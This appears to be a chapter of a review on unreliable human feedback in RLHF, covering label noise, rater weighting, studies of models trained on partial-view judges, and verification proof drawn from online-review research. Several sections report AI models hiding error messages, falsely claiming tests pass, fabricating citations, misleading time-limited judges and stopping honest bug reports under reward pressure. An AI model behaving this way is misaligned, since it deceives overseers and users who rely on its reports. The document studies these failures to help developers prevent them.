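Developers can also use reward models to find bad labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight reward models. About 7% of the labels matched none of the models, and another 19% matched only one to three. People then re-examined a sample. Of the labels that matched no model and that the new annotators also rejected, 64% were plain labelling mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of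 labels in the same dataset as noisy, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which trains a reward model on all the labels and then flips those that contradict its scores. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and produced better language models than the original labels did. The approach makes sense when most labels are right. But when most votes favour polish, the reward model will score B lower, and the votes for B that get flipped will be those of the raters who checked. Reward models trained on other data, like those Yeh and colleagues used, avoid this only if the raters who labelled that data didn't also favour polish.

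### Weight the raters

Rater weighting uses more information because it tracks each person's choices across many pairs. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each rater. The number is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for someone who clicks at random and −1 for someone who always prefers the worse item. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating these numbers, and it needs no questions with known answers.

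They tested the method on 250,249 judgements of which of two people looked older. It ranked the faces well even when simulated bad raters made up 44% of the raters, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model did much worse. Without added bad raters, the method raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, perhaps because the dataset's makers had already removed people who failed easy test questions. Each rater had made about 61 comparisons on average. In simulations, the method lost accuracy when the same number of comparisons came from more raters, so it probably suits paid annotators better than users who click once.

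Raters who go by polish are harder to deal with because they agree with one another. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) show that votes alone determine the rewards except for their sign, because reversing every reward and every rater's weight fits the votes equally well. Their method starts with equal weights, so the larger group determines the sign. In simulations with a reliable majority, it chose the correct sign about 99% of the time. With an unreliable majority, it can treat good raters as bad and bad raters as good. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison separately and also depends on most comparisons being reliable.

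Giving each rater a single weight is also too simple when a rater judges by polish. If the better reply is also the more polished one in three quarters of pairs, a rater who chooses the more polished reply 70% of the time is right 60% of the time overall. An algorithm will reasonably give that rater some weight, and the rater's labels will still push the reward model the wrong way in the remaining quarter of pairs.

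Developers can model the cue instead. Shejole and colleagues describe an older method, FactorBT, that treats each vote as a mixture of a judgement about quality and a response to known irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. Length could be one of these features. Shapira and colleagues propose a reward penalty for replies that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making false agreement more common. Both methods work only if someone names the cue in advance. They suit length better than the line "All tests pass", because a penalty on that line would also lower the reward for replies in which it is true.

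### Add some answers that someone has checked

A few pairs with known answers can show which group of raters to trust. Suppose 20 of 100 raters check the answers and 80 judge by polish. Each rater gets ten pairs with planted errors, balanced for polish as before, and must get at least eight right to pass. About 19 of the checking raters pass, along with about three of the others. Among those who pass, checking raters make up 86% of the group instead of 20%, and B's share of the votes rises from 42% to 81%.

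This filter removes 78 of the 100 raters, so the developer has to pay for more labels or accept a smaller dataset. It also assumes that raters treat ordinary pairs as they treat planted ones.

The developer can also use checked answers without removing any raters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies a method that weights noisy preference data using a separate target dataset. If raters have checked every pair in the target set, the weights can favour training examples that help the reward model predict checked judgements. With a target set of ordinary votes, the weights would reflect the raters' preference for polished answers.

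## Predict what a model learns when its judges cannot check

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically how an AI agent will behave if it learns from judges who see only part of what it did. The paper predicts that the agent will hide failures, waste effort on proving its successes, or both.

### A reward for how the work looks

Suppose an agent runs a series of commands, and a judge sees only the log file. Call the full sequence of events s and the log o. The sequence has a true value, G(s), which is the total reward the judge would give it if they knew everything. Since the judge sees only the log, they have to estimate how likely it is that each possible sequence s′ lies behind it. This estimate is the judge's belief, B(s′ | o). The judge then values the log at the average over those possibilities:

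G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

When the judge compares two logs, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these observed values instead of the true ones. A reward model trained on the comparisons therefore learns G_obs. Reinforcement learning then raises the average G_obs, so the agent learns to produce work that looks as good as possible to the judge.

The judge can be wrong in either direction:

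overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

If the work looks worth 4 and is worth 1, the overestimation error is 3 and the underestimation error is 0.

### An agent that hides its error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that has to install a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, worth another 10. The agent loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails. It can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the judge would take off one more point for that.

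A log that mentions only the driver now has two explanations. The agent may have stopped after the driver, which is worth 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the errors, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A judge who considers both equally likely will value the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the judge rates a hidden failure two points higher than a reported one even though it is one point worse.

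The table gives average values, assuming the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. "Suspicion" is the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

| What the agent does | True value | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
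| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training favours the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows deceptive inflation if the judge both overestimates its work more and rates it more highly than the work of the best possible agent. The definition concerns only the effect on the judge, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

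A model no longer benefits from hiding errors when the judge's suspicion rises above 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. The threshold is 83% when r is 1 and 50% when r is 5. A judge who penalizes hiding more heavily can therefore deter it with less suspicion.

But suspicion can also make training favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the driver. To a judge with 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a concealed failure and scores −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and usually failing visibly scores −2.5, so training favours the attempt, although it is actually 3.5 points worse than stopping. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result so that the judge underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how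 much they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next.

In another of their examples, no level of suspicion from the judge produces the right behaviour. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, while a failure leaves an error message. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the judge finds it annoying and marks it down by, say, one point. If the installation works half the time, the best choice is to install NumPy with the default log, which averages 2 points.

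A judge who sees nothing about NumPy has to guess whether the agent installed it. If the judge thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent does best by skipping the installation and taking credit for it. Below 30%, it does best by producing the long log. The default log is never the best choice, because it risks a visible failure and a success earns no more than doing nothing.

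### What the theorem guarantees

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If training on the judge's ratings produces an agent that isn't truly the best, and the best agent wouldn't have looked best to the judge, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Training on partial views can still produce the right agent, as it does in the CUDA example with an even chance of success and a judge with 90% suspicion.

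The proof needs several assumptions. The same events must always produce the same observation. The judge must choose between outputs according to their average value under the judge's belief, with as much randomness as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. The developer must have unlimited comparisons, and training must find the agent that maximises the learned reward. Real judges and training runs don't fully meet these assumptions, though Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Their experiments with simulated judges found thresholds almost exactly where the formulas predicted, which confirms the calculations but provides little evidence about human judges.

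The judge also doesn't know how this agent tends to behave. A judge who knew that perfectly, and reasoned perfectly from it, would rate the agent correctly on average even with an empty log. If the agent hid every failure, such a judge would allow for hidden failures when the log showed none. Raters rarely have this knowledge during training because the model keeps changing.

One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the judge believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the judge's choices can't show how much they value one over the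 other, however many ratings are collected.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea that a developer who knew what a rater thought had happened could credit the rating to that imagined event instead of the real one. According to the paper, however, nobody can specify human beliefs precisely. A record of which files and passages the rater opened would at least narrow down what they could have known.

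### Treat skimming as a partial view

Lang and colleagues' judges can't see the missing events, whereas a rater who skims could look but doesn't. This makes no difference to the reward model, because either way the rating depends only on what the person saw. A skimming rater is therefore a judge who sees only part of a reply, such as the headings and the last line. A rater who misjudges what they see has the same effect. In a 2017 experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong movement. *RLHS* (2025) points out that rating a reply before its consequences are known is a different problem, because it concerns what happens to the user afterwards.

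Applying the theory to skimming is an interpretation, and two of the theory's assumptions fit it poorly. The theory assumes that the same reply always produces the same observation, but a rater doesn't skim the same way every time. It also leaves out agents that report their own results to the judge, as reply A does in the opening example when it states that all tests pass.

The central calculation still works if the model's report counts as part of what the rater sees. Suppose a repair that passes every test is worth 10 points to the developer, an incomplete repair with an honest report is worth 4, and an incomplete repair with a false report is worth 0. A rater who skims the false report and believes its claim that "All tests pass" with probability t values that reply at 10t, and so prefers it to the honest one whenever t is above 40%. A rater who runs the tests values the reply with the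 false report at 0 and the honest one at 4.

This gives developers something to measure, namely how often raters believe an unsupported claim of success. It also suggests that false claims of this kind earn more reward as models become more honest, because more such claims are true and raters have better reason to trust them.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They asked people to judge a model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they saw.

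In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 judges were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the story, but had only three minutes to decide. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so someone reading 240 words a minute would finish about a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

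For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of story. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person and another.

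| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, task judgements | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges approved, rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 for programs. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are only two answers to choose from.

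The judges put at least as much effort into the trained model's output as into the original's. They used the full three minutes on stories from both versions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A developer could not have told from time logs or test counts that the judgements were getting worse.

The programs show how this can happen. In one case, the original model's program was wrong and passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but it was laid out clearly enough that judges noticed a missing condition just by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its tangled structure was hard to follow, so a judge wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all of them. In general, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. They also avoided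 lines that experienced programmers check first, such as one that might read past the end of a list.

These programmers ran tests, and a record of those runs would have counted as proof of checking. They still approved bad programs because the model had been trained with a reward based on only the two easiest tests, which were about as easy as their own. When Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded only programs that passed every test, correctness went up and judges approved far fewer wrong programs.

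The experiment can show that a model trained on a weak reward learned habits that also fooled people with little time. It doesn't directly test hurried raters as a source of training data, because the time-limited judges evaluated the finished models and none of their ratings went into training. The people behind the task-specific reward model had worked without a time limit.

### The reward model that never saw the story

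Researchers who had planned to build on the reading experiment later re-examined its code and found that the reward model never received the story. Its input was the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the same inputs for the task-specific reward model.

The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether these excerpts contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. If the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can do little to improve its score except argue more persuasively. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

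For the version trained with Arena votes, they then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. In one run, they also gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. They counted a run as gaming the reward if the reward rose while accuracy fell.

| Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Gaming |
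|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut | About 50% | Yes |
| Newer model, revised prompts | Cut | Close to guessing | No |
| Newer model, revised prompts | Full | Above 70% | No |

The full stories clearly made a large difference to accuracy. They can't fully explain why the gaming stopped, though, because it had already stopped in the run where the stories were still cut. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which. Their definition of gaming is also narrow. It wouldn't include a model whose arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, but those arguments might still mislead a reader in a hurry.

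The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from letting the reward model check the story. The researchers restored the text to the model and the reward model at the same time, and a model that can read the story will answer better whether or not the reward model can read it too. Someone deciding whether to make raters open sources would need an experiment in which the model always has the full story and only the reward model's access changes.

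The original team replied that they had deliberately made the reward flawed to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They also wrote that common training software cuts off long texts, and that developers with less computing power than the largest labs may face the same limits. The critics had already addressed part of this by pointing out that judges in the earlier study that inspired the design didn't see the whole story either, but had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

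Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. A reward model that doesn't see the story is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who never opens the source, and it closely matches Lang and colleagues' theory. But the reading experiment is weak evidence about the standard RLHF process, because a careful developer would consider it a mistake to leave out the source text. The paper presented its set-up as a standard process and didn't discuss the missing text.

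The re-examination also left much untested. The researchers didn't repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would find the newer model's mistakes more or less convincing. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, and they ran only small checks on the programming task. These showed that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

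The programming result is therefore the strongest part of the original claim. A reward that ran only easy tests produced programs that passed people's easy tests, and a reward that ran every test largely avoided this. But the experiment used one small model and ten human judges, and the increase in the judges' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reading result supports a narrower claim, that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when neither it nor its grader has the evidence. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

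### Assurances that nobody checked

Falsely reporting that tests passed is one way a model can imply that it has verified something when it hasn't. Yang and colleagues' counts of false work reports show that this happens in practice, but not whether ratings cause it. Three other studies come closer to testing that, although none varied how thoroughly human raters checked.

A citation implies that a source exists and supports the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open-weight models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the post-trained models but not in most of the raw ones, a difference of 47.8 points in the main analysis. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference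 model on the surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

A rater who counts references without opening them would have the same preference. But that doesn't prove that such raters caused the fabrication. The models may have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite sources they don't have. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The study's conclusion on whether reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because the experiment never changed the reward.

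Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The models, which came from the *RLHS* project, acted as shopping assistants. The user could see only a product's price, while the assistant had a table of features with some entries blank. When the entry for the feature the user wanted was blank, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Even when the table showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

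This is close to Lang and colleagues' prediction, since the person giving the rating can't see the fact in question and a positive answer looks better. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. By this measure the model hadn't become much more confused, but its statements followed its beliefs less closely. The training ratings came from AI models standing in for users, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% on the shopping task, but by only 9.4% and 4.2% on two broader benchmarks.

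These assistants also learned to make more statements that were true but misleading because they left out something important. Checking individual sentences wouldn't catch these omissions. After training, they did more damage to users' choices than unverified claims did.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide the best evidence that the reward itself can cause false assurances, because they changed the reward and observed the result. They showed small coding models Python functions, half of which contained a bug. A model could answer that the function was correct, which earned a reward of b without any check. Or it could answer that the function had a bug and give an input meant to make it fail, which earned r if the function failed on that input and nothing otherwise.

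Suppose the model finds a working input in a fraction p of its attempts on buggy functions. Reporting the bug then earns p × r on average, and calling the function correct earns b every time. Honest reporting should survive if

p × r > b

One of the coding models started with p at 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked assurance. In all seven conditions that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, including logic puzzles and mathematics problems, no run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty, while most runs well below it did. On one of the logic tasks, a simple test of the model's internal activity could still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one after the collapse, so the model still had the information but had stopped reporting it.

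They also tested whether the check itself matters or only the average reward. In a control they called the lottery, models were rewarded at random for reporting a problem, with an average reward that initially matched that of the real check. On the simpler logic puzzles, with rewards set slightly below the threshold, all four models trained with the real check recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. With a real check, better evidence earns the model a higher reward, an incentive the lottery lacks.

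These rewards came from a program, and the models were far smaller than current commercial ones, but the arithmetic suggests a problem for human ratings. If a rater gives equal credit to an unchecked "this works" and a well-supported bug report, the model can expect more reward for the assurance whenever it isn't certain to find the bug. Raters who mark down bad news make the imbalance worse.

Raising the reward for bug reports helps only up to a point. When Bottman and Oblomkov set it at three times the break-even level, both coding models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy, even though invented bugs earned no reward. A developer who raises the reward for finding faults therefore also needs to track how often the model reports faults in sound work.

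## Choose what counts as proof that a rater checked

To stop rewarding false assurances, a developer has to know which raters checked them. Online shops have an easier version of this problem because a purchase leaves a record. Researchers have compared reviews with and without that record, and the differences can help a developer decide what to ask of raters.

### Reviews without a purchase

In *Reviews Without a Purchase*, Anderson and Simester (2014) matched the reviews on a clothing retailer's website with its sales records. Nobody else sold the retailer's products, so the records covered nearly every purchase. For about 5% of the reviews, they found no record that the reviewer had bought the item. According to Kellogg Insight's *Good Customers, Bad Reviews* (2013), these reviewers were twice as likely as verified buyers to give the lowest rating, and Anderson estimated that their reviews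 cost the company 1% to 2% of its revenue.

The reviewers were unlikely to be working for competitors. They included more than 12,000 of the retailer's best customers, who had made over 150 purchases each on average. Anderson thinks they saw themselves as unofficial brand managers. They often used phrases such as "carry more" and "go back to", which make sense as requests to the company but not as advice to shoppers. They also kept buying from the retailer, so a grudge seems a less likely motive. Their reviews were about 40% longer than the others but less likely to describe how an item fitted or felt. Length was therefore a poor sign that a reviewer had used the product, and details that come from wearing it were a better one.

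False reviews can make a hotel look better or worse than it is. TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone, while Expedia accepted them only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 American hotels. The average rating was 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. That gap doesn't prove that anyone posted false reviews, because the sites may attract different travellers.

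Mayzlin and colleagues therefore looked at which hotels had most to gain from cheating. A fake review helps one hotel, but if its owner is caught, every hotel in the group can suffer. When an executive at an Irish hotel asked for positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. Small owners of independent hotels have less to lose. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. After allowing for the pattern on Expedia, independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews there than chain hotels with large owners. Hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more one-star and two-star reviews than isolated hotels.

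TripAdvisor users may prefer small independent hotels, which could explain the extra praise. They seem less likely to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, so the evidence for fake criticism is stronger. The method compares types of hotel, so it can't measure the total number of fake reviews.

Fake reviews of books seem to be mostly positive. Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane (2022), in *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms*, analysed 336,043 book reviews written before and after reviewers could have their purchases verified. Fake reviews became less common, and average ratings fell. The remaining reviews were longer, more helpful and came from more experienced reviewers.

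The direction of the bias depends on who benefits from a false review. Authors and publishers gain from praising their own books, and in 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed that some had done so. They have less reason to attack other books, because someone who buys one book on a subject may well buy another. A traveller needs only one hotel room, so a hotel can gain from criticising its neighbour. The clothing retailer's loyal customers had no money at stake but wanted to influence what it sold. Raters who don't check may favour confident replies on one task and reject unfamiliar ones on another, so a developer can't correct for unverified votes by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

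### What Amazon's badge changed

In September 2009, Amazon began to put a "Verified Purchase" badge on reviews from people who had bought the product on its site. It still accepted reviews from everyone else. In *What happens when platforms disclose the purchase history associated with product reviews?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that after this change, reviews without the badge became longer, while those with it contained more information that other reviews lacked. But badged reviews received fewer helpfulness votes than unbadged ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to readers' concern that buyers are inclined from the start to like the product more than other people do.

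According to a summary of the paper by Peking University HSBC Business School (2025), where Zeng works, readers were especially sceptical of very positive reviews with a badge. The badge still increased a review's influence when the reviewer was experienced or the product was new or expensive.

Other evidence suggests that readers preferred badged reviews. Kokkodis and Lappas (2016), in *The Relationship Between Disclosing Purchase Information and Reputation Systems in Electronic Markets*, paired badged reviews with unbadged ones similar in wording, star rating and number of votes. The badged reviews had a larger share of helpful votes, by 5.6 percentage points for books and 3.6 points for electronics. However, the review's date isn't among the matching variables they list, and many of the unbadged book reviews were written before the badge existed. The two results may also be compatible,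 because a review can receive fewer votes and still have a larger share of helpful ones.

Kokkodis and Lappas also made a better comparison by following the same products on Amazon's American and British sites, since the British site had no badge until 2012. After the American site introduced the badge, the share of votes marking its book reviews as helpful rose by 7.7% relative to the British site, counting reviews with and without a badge. The average rating of books rose by about 0.02 stars, which is too little to matter and is in the opposite direction from the result of the later study of book reviews.

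In *Revealed Preference in Online Reviews*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied 14,065 Amazon reviews of tablet computers. In weekly averages, readers called 67.1% of badged reviews and 66.8% of unbadged ones helpful. The share of reviews with a badge predicted a tablet's sales better than its average rating did. But that share may partly reflect earlier sales, because a tablet that sells well on Amazon will also collect more reviews from Amazon buyers.

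These studies suggest that a badge changes how people write, including people who don't have one, but they don't settle whether it makes readers trust a review. If a developer marks some votes as proven, other raters may try to compensate with longer explanations, as Amazon's unbadged reviewers did. The developer shouldn't count that length as evidence of checking. It also doesn't need to show the mark to other raters, who might copy the proven vote or distrust it.

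A badge proves only that the reviewer had access to the product and can't rule out payment. Park, Shin and Xie (2023) point out in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews* that some badged reviews may come from buyers who didn't disclose a reward from the seller.

### What written reasons added

Many developers already have a form of proof in their data, because they ask annotators to explain their choices. Nvidia has published two large datasets with such explanations. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of replies, say how much better one was and give their reasons. They then trained several kinds of reward model on the results, including one that read both replies and wrote its verdict as text, so it could be trained with or without the annotators' reasons.

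| What the reward model learned to write | Accuracy on RewardBench | Difficult chat comparisons | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which reply was better | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |
| A short statement of the preference | 88.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| A full explanation and the preference | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

The explanations helped slightly with difficult chat comparisons but lowered accuracy on maths and code by six points. Reward models that only gave each reply a number did better still, at 91.5% to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out why a reply is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, written without a fixed structure.

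This experiment tested the reasons as training text. It couldn't test whether having to give reasons made annotators check more, because every annotator gave them, including those whose bare choices produced the 90.0%. To measure that effect, a developer would have to ask a random half of the annotators for reasons and compare the accuracy of the two groups' choices.

The high agreement in the final dataset isn't evidence of checking either, because much of it came from filtering. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the original labels to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs on which those labels differed widely or averaged out to no preference.

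The second dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had stricter rules. Annotators wrote 10 to 50 words about each choice, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. The guidelines encouraged web searches, for example to check facts, but prohibited language models.

A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons was nevertheless poor at recognising correct code. On the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts, it chose the right answer 54.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model trained on the earlier dataset, which had no coding requests, scored the same. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety, the coding model was right 94.0% of the time when the better reply was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse reply was.

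Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions caused this, because they asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. If so, the annotators did what the developer wanted, and the test measured something narrower than what they were asked to judge. But a reward model with the same tendency would probably choose the polished reply in the opening example. A reason such as "clearer comments" can be honest without being evidence that the code works. The developer therefore needs separate votes on correctness and style, with proof attached to the vote on correctness.

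Reward models that wrote their own critique before giving a score did slightly better, with 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench, but they needed more than 100 times as much computation for each judgement. These models learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning and started from a different language model that was already trained to reason, so the result isn't evidence for asking people to explain their judgements.

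### Six forms of proof

Proof is useful if raters who haven't checked can rarely produce it. Suppose 20% of raters check, and a developer asks everyone for a written reason. If 95% of the raters who checked and 90% of the others give an acceptable one, 21% of the acceptable reasons come from raters who checked, so the developer has learned almost nothing about who checked. If the developer instead asks for a detail from a test log, which 90% of the raters who checked and 5% of the others can supply, 82% of the correct answers come from raters who checked.

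The table compares six possible forms of proof. The times are rough estimates for a reply of a few hundred words.

| Proof | Extra time | How raters could fake it | Tasks it suits | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 1–2 minutes | Describe the reply, or ask a chatbot | Tone, clarity, taste | People who find writing hard or work in a second language |
| Quoted passage | 1–3 minutes | Copy any sentence that looks relevant | Summaries, questions about a document | Few people, if the text is in a language they read |
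| Opened source | 2–10 minutes | Open the page and ignore it | Citations, factual claims | People without a subscription or the background to follow the source |
| Test the rater wrote | 5–20 minutes | Write a test that any program passes | Code, calculations | People who can't program |
| Execution log | 1–5 minutes | Start the run and ignore the result | Code that already has tests | People without a suitable computer, unless the labelling tool runs the code |
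| Report after use | Days or weeks | Invent an outcome | Advice, plans, finished software | People who gave up on the output or never came back |

Written reasons are the easiest proof to fake, and people can produce fluent ones for choices they never made. Such reasons suit questions of taste, where there is nothing to look up and the reason may be the most useful thing a rater can offer.

Software can check whether a quoted passage appears in the source, but a rater can find a plausible sentence by searching for a keyword. The developer should ask for the passage that supports or contradicts one particular claim, so that a second person can judge the answer in a few seconds.

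A record that the rater opened a source is the closest equivalent to proof of purchase. The labelling tool needs a built-in browser to record this, because it can't track what raters open elsewhere. Requiring raters to quote the relevant passage as well makes the evidence much stronger, because they then have to do more than open the page.

Specific details are good proof of checking only if people who didn't check couldn't get them. Mayzlin and colleagues make this point about software for detecting fake hotel reviews. In one study, genuine reviews contained more about the hotel's layout than fake ones did, but the people who wrote the fakes had never been there. A hotel employee writing a fake review could describe the layout. Similarly, a rater who hasn't read a well-known article can ask a chatbot for a detail from it, but can't ask a chatbot for the result of a test that has just run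 inside the labelling tool.

Writing a test takes work, but the rater's test may be too easy to pass. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote their own tests and still approved many wrong programs. A developer can screen for weak tests by running each one on a copy of the program with a deliberate fault, a technique called mutation testing. If the test passes on both the original and the faulty copy, it can't detect that fault.

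An execution log takes little effort to produce when the project already has tests. The labelling tool should run the tests and save the full output, because raters could edit or reuse a log they upload themselves. The developer can then ask the rater a question that only someone who read the log can answer.

Reports after use can reveal faults that every earlier check missed, but they arrive late. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so if a user takes a week to report back, the model could have gone through more than 30 versions by then. Users who abandoned a bad output may never report at all, which makes selection bias worse. These reports are therefore better for finding what the other checks miss than for routine training.

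Any of these requirements also changes whose preferences the developer collects. If only programmers can supply proof, the labels will reflect what programmers find clear. That does no harm when raters are judging whether a test passed, but to find out whether a beginner can follow the explanation, the developer should ask beginners and accept their votes without proof.

### Which proof would expose the false report?

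The six forms of proof differ greatly in how well they would expose the false test report in reply A of the opening example.

A rater who skims could choose A and write "clear, well organised and confirms that the tests pass". This describes A accurately but is a bad reason to choose it. A quoted passage is slightly better evidence of checking if the developer asks for the sentences on which the replies disagree. The rater then has to notice that only one reply reports a failure, though the quotations don't show which reply is right.

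A rater could verify the agent's claim about its test run by opening the record of the run, as long as the record is complete. This wouldn't have helped in Yang and colleagues' "All clean" case because the agent had filtered the output.

A test that the rater wrote could make matters worse. Most of the repair works, so a simple test will probably pass. The rater may then conclude that A's report is true and B's concerns are unfounded.

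The best proof in this case is a log of the project's own tests, run by the labelling tool. Both replies contain the same code, so one run covers both. B already names the failing test, so a rater could copy the name without opening the log. In the follow-up question, the developer should therefore ask for something that appears in neither reply, such as the value that the failing test expected. A rater who can answer that has at least found the failure, and is then unlikely to believe A.

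A report after use would come too late to help the developer who asked for the repair. It might never come if the failing test covers a situation that rarely arises. A user who received only A would have no reason to connect a later fault with a claim made weeks earlier.

### Require proof, pay for it or record it

A developer can refuse votes that come without proof, pay extra for proof, or accept every vote and give more weight to those with proof.

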